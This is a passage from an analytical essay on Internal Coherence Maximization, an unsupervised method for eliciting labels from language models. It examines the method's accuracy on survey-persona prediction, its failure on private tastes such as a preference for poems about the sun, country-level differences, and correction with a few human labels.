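A search for mutually predictable labels could reinforce this exaggeration. Suppose 55% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats support some policy (invented figures). A model that overstates the gap between the parties may predict that most Republicans oppose it, and "oppose" will also fit better with their other labels. The search would then choose the wrong label with high confidence. Bang and colleagues didn't test ICM. ICM's labels for Republicans on the party survey were 90% accurate, so such errors can't have been common there.

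Other evidence favours ICM, at least for the survey task. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two chat models the attributes of 14,000 real respondents from 28 European countries and asked 15 questions about their attitudes. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answers of people who share those attributes. The real respondents' own answers correlated with those typical answers at only 0.44, since real people deviate from their type. But the models' answers correlated at just 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular person they were imitating. A model can therefore predict what a kind of person usually says well even if it predicts individuals' answers poorly, and the most common answer in a survey depends on what each kind of person usually says.

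Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two chat models the attributes of US respondents to the World Values Survey. They found no clear overall improvement in agreement with the respondents' real answers, and in many cases agreement fell. ICM's gain over a persona description alone is therefore an achievement. Its labels evidently contain information about real majorities that the description doesn't bring out.

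A base model may have memorised some of that information from published survey results or news reports about them. Mahbub and colleagues don't check for this. Memorised polls would still be accurate information about a group, but they wouldn't help with a question that no pollster has asked, where a method without human labels would be most useful.

When outsiders correctly guess what most members of a group think, accuracy on majority answers can't show whether ICM's labels reflect the group's own views or outsiders' beliefs about them. A better test would use questions on which outsiders misjudge the majority's view, which researchers could find by surveying both members and outsiders. If ICM's labels matched the outsiders' beliefs on those questions, a high score on other questions would show only that outsiders' stereotypes of the group are usually right.

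## Personal tastes and groups the model knows little about

A model can use stereotypes to predict a group's preferences, but its pretraining text may contain nothing about one person's taste. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on the taste of an imagined person who loves poems about the sun, because they expected ICM to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the team filtered them so that exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the word "sun". That poem was always labeled as the better one in the golden labels. The team's prompt to the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

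### Why no search can find a private preference

Imagine another reader who always prefers the poem without the sun. For both readers, the search has the same poems, the same question and the same model, so it produces the same labels, apart from random variation between runs. If those labels match the sun lover's taste on a share $a$ of the pairs, they match the sun avoider's taste on $1-a$, and the average is

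$$\tfrac12\big[a + (1-a)\big] = \tfrac12.$$

A better score or a longer search could change $a$ but not the average. If the search favoured sun poems, it would serve one reader well and the other badly. Serving both requires information about who is asking, which ICM doesn't have.

Llama can surely detect the word "sun" in a poem, and labels that always prefer the poem containing it might even get a high ICM score. They obey the mirror rule, since they never rank each of two poems above the other, and a model that had read a hundred pairs labelled this way could probably infer the pattern and predict the next label with confidence. But labels that favour the longer poem, or the one that rhymes, could score just as well, and so could the reverse of each. Only the word "better" can raise one set's score above another's, and it favours whatever people usually praise in a poem.

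A few of the reader's own choices would supply the missing information. Suppose 1,000 simple rules are equally plausible, and each ranks the first poem higher in half the pairs, independently of the others. Each choice the reader makes then eliminates about half of the remaining rules, so about ten choices would leave only the rule about the sun.

### Telling three failures apart

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to a concept that isn't "salient" to the model, but that description covers failures with different remedies. In one kind, the concept is a private taste, such as the love of sun poems, which nothing in the prompt or the pretraining text connects to the word "better". In another, the model has the concept and the prompt names it, but the labels follow a more prominent feature, as when labels for factual correctness followed political leaning. In a third, the prompt names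 a group, but the pretraining text contains little about its members or was mostly written by outsiders.

Bad labels look much the same in all three cases. A developer with a few dozen trusted labels could try two changes and see which one raises accuracy:

| Cause of failure | State the rule in the prompt | Add correctly labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Private taste | Large gain | Large gain from a few examples |
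| Outcompeted concept | Little gain, since the prompt already names the concept | Large gain if some examples separate the concept from its rival |
| Thinly known group | No short rule to state | Gradual gain, mostly on related questions |

Only some of these predictions have experimental support. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), language models summarised texts for simulated users with hidden preferences. When the users volunteered comments instead of only answering questions, success rates often approached 100%, so the models could usually satisfy a preference once they knew it. For outcompeted concepts, Canavan and colleagues found that naming the concept plainly in the prompt often wasn't enough. The predictions are also hardest to check where unsupervised elicitation would be most useful, because nobody can supply trusted labels there.

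One clue that requires no labels is the model's own explanation of how it is labelling. A reader of the forum post by Wen and colleagues asked for this explanation every 100 calls while replicating the method. The model described its TruthfulQA labels as separating accurate claims from myths. It described its labels for a set of everyday moral dilemmas as separating restraint and principle from assertive risk-taking for a moral end. A developer who wanted labels for right and wrong would have reason to be suspicious of the second description. But a model's explanation may not match the rule it actually follows.

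### Countries and parties behind the averages

On average, ICM's labels raised the accuracy of survey predictions as much as golden labels did. Mahbub and colleagues found large differences between the groups behind that average:

| Group | Accuracy of ICM's labels | Effect on predictions, compared with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 86.1% | Large gain |
| Jordan | 78.9% | Large gain |
| Russia | 79.4% | No significant gain |
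| Nigeria | 76.9% | No significant gain |
| Brazil | 75.0% | Drop |
| US Democrats | 89.3% | Significant gain |
| US Republicans | 90.1% | Significant gain |
| US Independents | 76.5% | No significant gain |

Label accuracy explains only part of this pattern. Jordan and Russia had about equally accurate labels, but only Jordan gained a lot. The percentages suggest totals of about 100 claims per country. The margin of error would then be about eight points, so the differences among the lower figures may be due to chance.

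Mahbub and colleagues attribute the weak results to groups being underrepresented in the pretraining data. This is plausible for Nigeria, but they didn't measure how much text the data contains about each country. It is less plausible for Britain, which was among the three countries with the lowest accuracy using ICM's labels. English-language text about Britain is plentiful, and 83.5% of ICM's labels for Britain were correct. British opinion may have been closely divided on many of the questions, which would make the most common answer hard for any method to predict. Comparing ICM's labels with golden labels for each country would help distinguish these explanations.

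Results also varied by type of user in the Persona-Tailoring data, which describes each user's taste in words. For users who want empathetic coaching, ICM's labels raised accuracy from 85.0% to 96.7%. For those who want scholarly, nuanced answers, only 58.4% of the labels were correct, and accuracy rose from 65.8% to 70.0%. A description therefore gives the search some guidance, but the model has to interpret "nuanced" much more than it would "contains the word sun".

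### Asking a person about the least certain labels

Mahbub and colleagues propose a remedy that uses a small number of human labels:

1. Run ICM on all of a group's survey questions.
2. Calculate how confidently the model predicts each label from the others, and pick the labels with the lowest confidence.
3. Ask a person for the correct answers to those questions.
4. Fix these answers, so that the search can't change them, and run ICM again to relabel everything else.

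They tested one round of this on Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. Each of a country's four searches received a single human label. For comparison, they also chose questions at random, and by active learning, which here means asking about the questions on which the chat model was least confident in its own predictions. The table gives test accuracy, with the accuracy of the labels in brackets:

| Country | Least certain ICM label | Active learning | Random question |
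|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.76 (0.90) | 0.72 (0.83) | 0.61 (0.77) |
| Indonesia | 0.61 (0.75) | 0.54 (0.72) | 0.54 (0.81) |
| Nigeria | 0.70 (0.92) | 0.37 (0.61) | 0.42 (0.79) |

The result for Nigeria is striking, but the starting accuracy is unclear. The text describes a gain of more than 30 points from a "roughly even baseline", while a caption gives the gain as 33%. If accuracy rose by 33 points, it started at 0.37, which isn't roughly even. If it rose by a third, it started at about 0.53, in which case the labels from random questions and active learning made the predictions worse.

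Labels can apparently be less accurate elsewhere even when the model is given a correct one. Nigeria's labels were 77% accurate in the main experiment, without human help, but only 61% accurate after active learning supplied a correct answer in each search. This suggests that results vary a lot between searches. The interactive experiments used a single random seed, so it's unclear how much of the advantage of asking about uncertain labels would remain in a rerun. Repeating each condition with ten seeds would be a simple check.

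It is also unclear how Mahbub and colleagues selected the countries. According to the main text, they took the three with the lowest accuracy, but according to an appendix, they took the three where the methods differed significantly. The other countries showed no significant change. These presumably include Brazil and Russia, where ICM's labels had also failed to help.

The experiment took its "human" labels from existing survey data, using the most common answer in each group. That is much better information than one member of the group could give. If 60% of Nigerians hold some view, a randomly chosen Nigerian gives the majority answer 60% of the time. Taking the majority answer of 25 people would raise this to about 85%. Collecting four human labels for a group therefore means running four small surveys.

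The coherence of the labels fell in all three countries as accuracy rose. The drop is expected because the best score among label sets that include a fixed answer can't exceed the best score among all label sets. A wrong answer from a person could also lower coherence, so we can't tell from the drop whether the correction was right. But the drop does show that the search had been selecting labels that were more coherent and less accurate, a failure that any theory of coherence as a guide to truth has to rule out.

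### What a few labels can repair

One fixed answer can change many labels if the model is nearly undecided between two coherent sets. Suppose the person's answer has a probability of 0.9 given the other labels in the right set and 0.2 given those in the wrong set (invented numbers). Fixing the answer then moves the balance toward the right set by $\ln(0.9/0.2)$, or about 1.5, if we ignore its effect on the predictions of the other labels. But if there are 100 labels, with an average probability of 0.90 in the wrong set and 0.88 in the right one, the wrong set starts ahead by $100 \times \ln(0.90/0.88)$, or about 2.2. The search would then keep the wrong set and leave the person's answer as an exception.

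Several answers that all point the same way would overcome a lead of this size, but they can't supply facts unrelated to the questions people answered. Knowing what most Nigerians think about religion may help a model predict what they think about the family, but probably not what they think about a particular trade agreement. In a comment on the ICM forum post, another reader asked whether a few labels could take a model beyond what its pretraining covered. Mahbub and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this, because the gains for Nigeria may have come from knowledge the model already had.

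Wrong labels can also get high confidence if they all follow one pattern, such as a professor's opinion, because each mistake fits the others. The procedure would then ask about the few labels that break the pattern. Adding a few randomly chosen questions would at least give an unbiased estimate of how many confident labels are wrong.

Even when low confidence does indicate an error, the question may not be the most useful one to ask. Suppose the model is evenly split on a question about daylight saving time that is unrelated to any other, and gives a probability of 0.7 to one answer on a question about religion that would help predict ten others (invented numbers). The procedure selects the daylight saving question, which provides much less information than the religion question would.

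There is little other evidence on correcting ICM's labels by hand. *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* separately analyzes human corrections on the US party survey, and claims only that such corrections may support limited revisions after the search. That analysis used different data from the thesis's main benchmark.

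### Learning one person's preferences from a few questions

The simplest way to learn an individual's tastes is to ask. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a language model asked people open-ended questions about what they wanted. This took people less effort than labeling examples or writing a prompt, and was sometimes more accurate. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a method that generates a pool of responses to one request, shows the user a few pairs, and uses the choices to select a final response. This method would work for the sun lover, but the user has to choose between pairs again for each new request.

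Other researchers try to learn more from each answer a user gives by learning which preferences go together. Bose, Li and colleagues (*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, 2026) learned these patterns from complete profiles of simulated users, who differed in how they wanted questions answered. For example, a user who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions. Their system asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of the profile.

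The team scored responses on a scale where a generic response gets 0% and one based on the user's full profile gets 100%. The system scored between 77% and 87% in four subject areas. Assuming average preferences, without asking any questions, already scored between 72% and 82%. When the team removed the learned connections, the system stayed near that baseline however many questions it asked. Choosing the questions carefully mattered much less. Five carefully chosen questions closed 24% of the gap, while five random ones closed 21%. The 28-point advantage over random questions for Nigeria looks unusually large by comparison, although the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

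In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the answers of 3,956 World Values Survey respondents in the US and the UK. The model turns a few of a new respondent's answers into a profile of 32 numbers, which then adjusts the activations of a chat model. The system picks the question whose answer should reveal most about the person's other answers, and stops when the remaining questions should reveal too little. It stopped after an average of eight of the 131 questions and kept 94% of the improvement that came from the person's full set of answers, while two questions gave 70%.

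This efficiency depends on thousands of other people having answered long questionnaires. ICM does not need them because it relies on patterns in pretraining text. The efficiency was also lower on PrimeX, a different survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs, where the system asked roughly a quarter of the available questions and kept 62.5% of the improvement. Personalising the model reduced accuracy on PrimeX by 3.7 points on questions where the respondent agreed with the majority, though gains on minority views outweighed this loss.

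Both systems predict the preferences they haven't asked about from the ones that usually accompany them. Xu and colleagues suggest asking more questions of users whose answers fit the usual patterns poorly, but they haven't tested this. If a user's love of sun poems went with no other preference, the systems wouldn't detect it until someone asked about poems.
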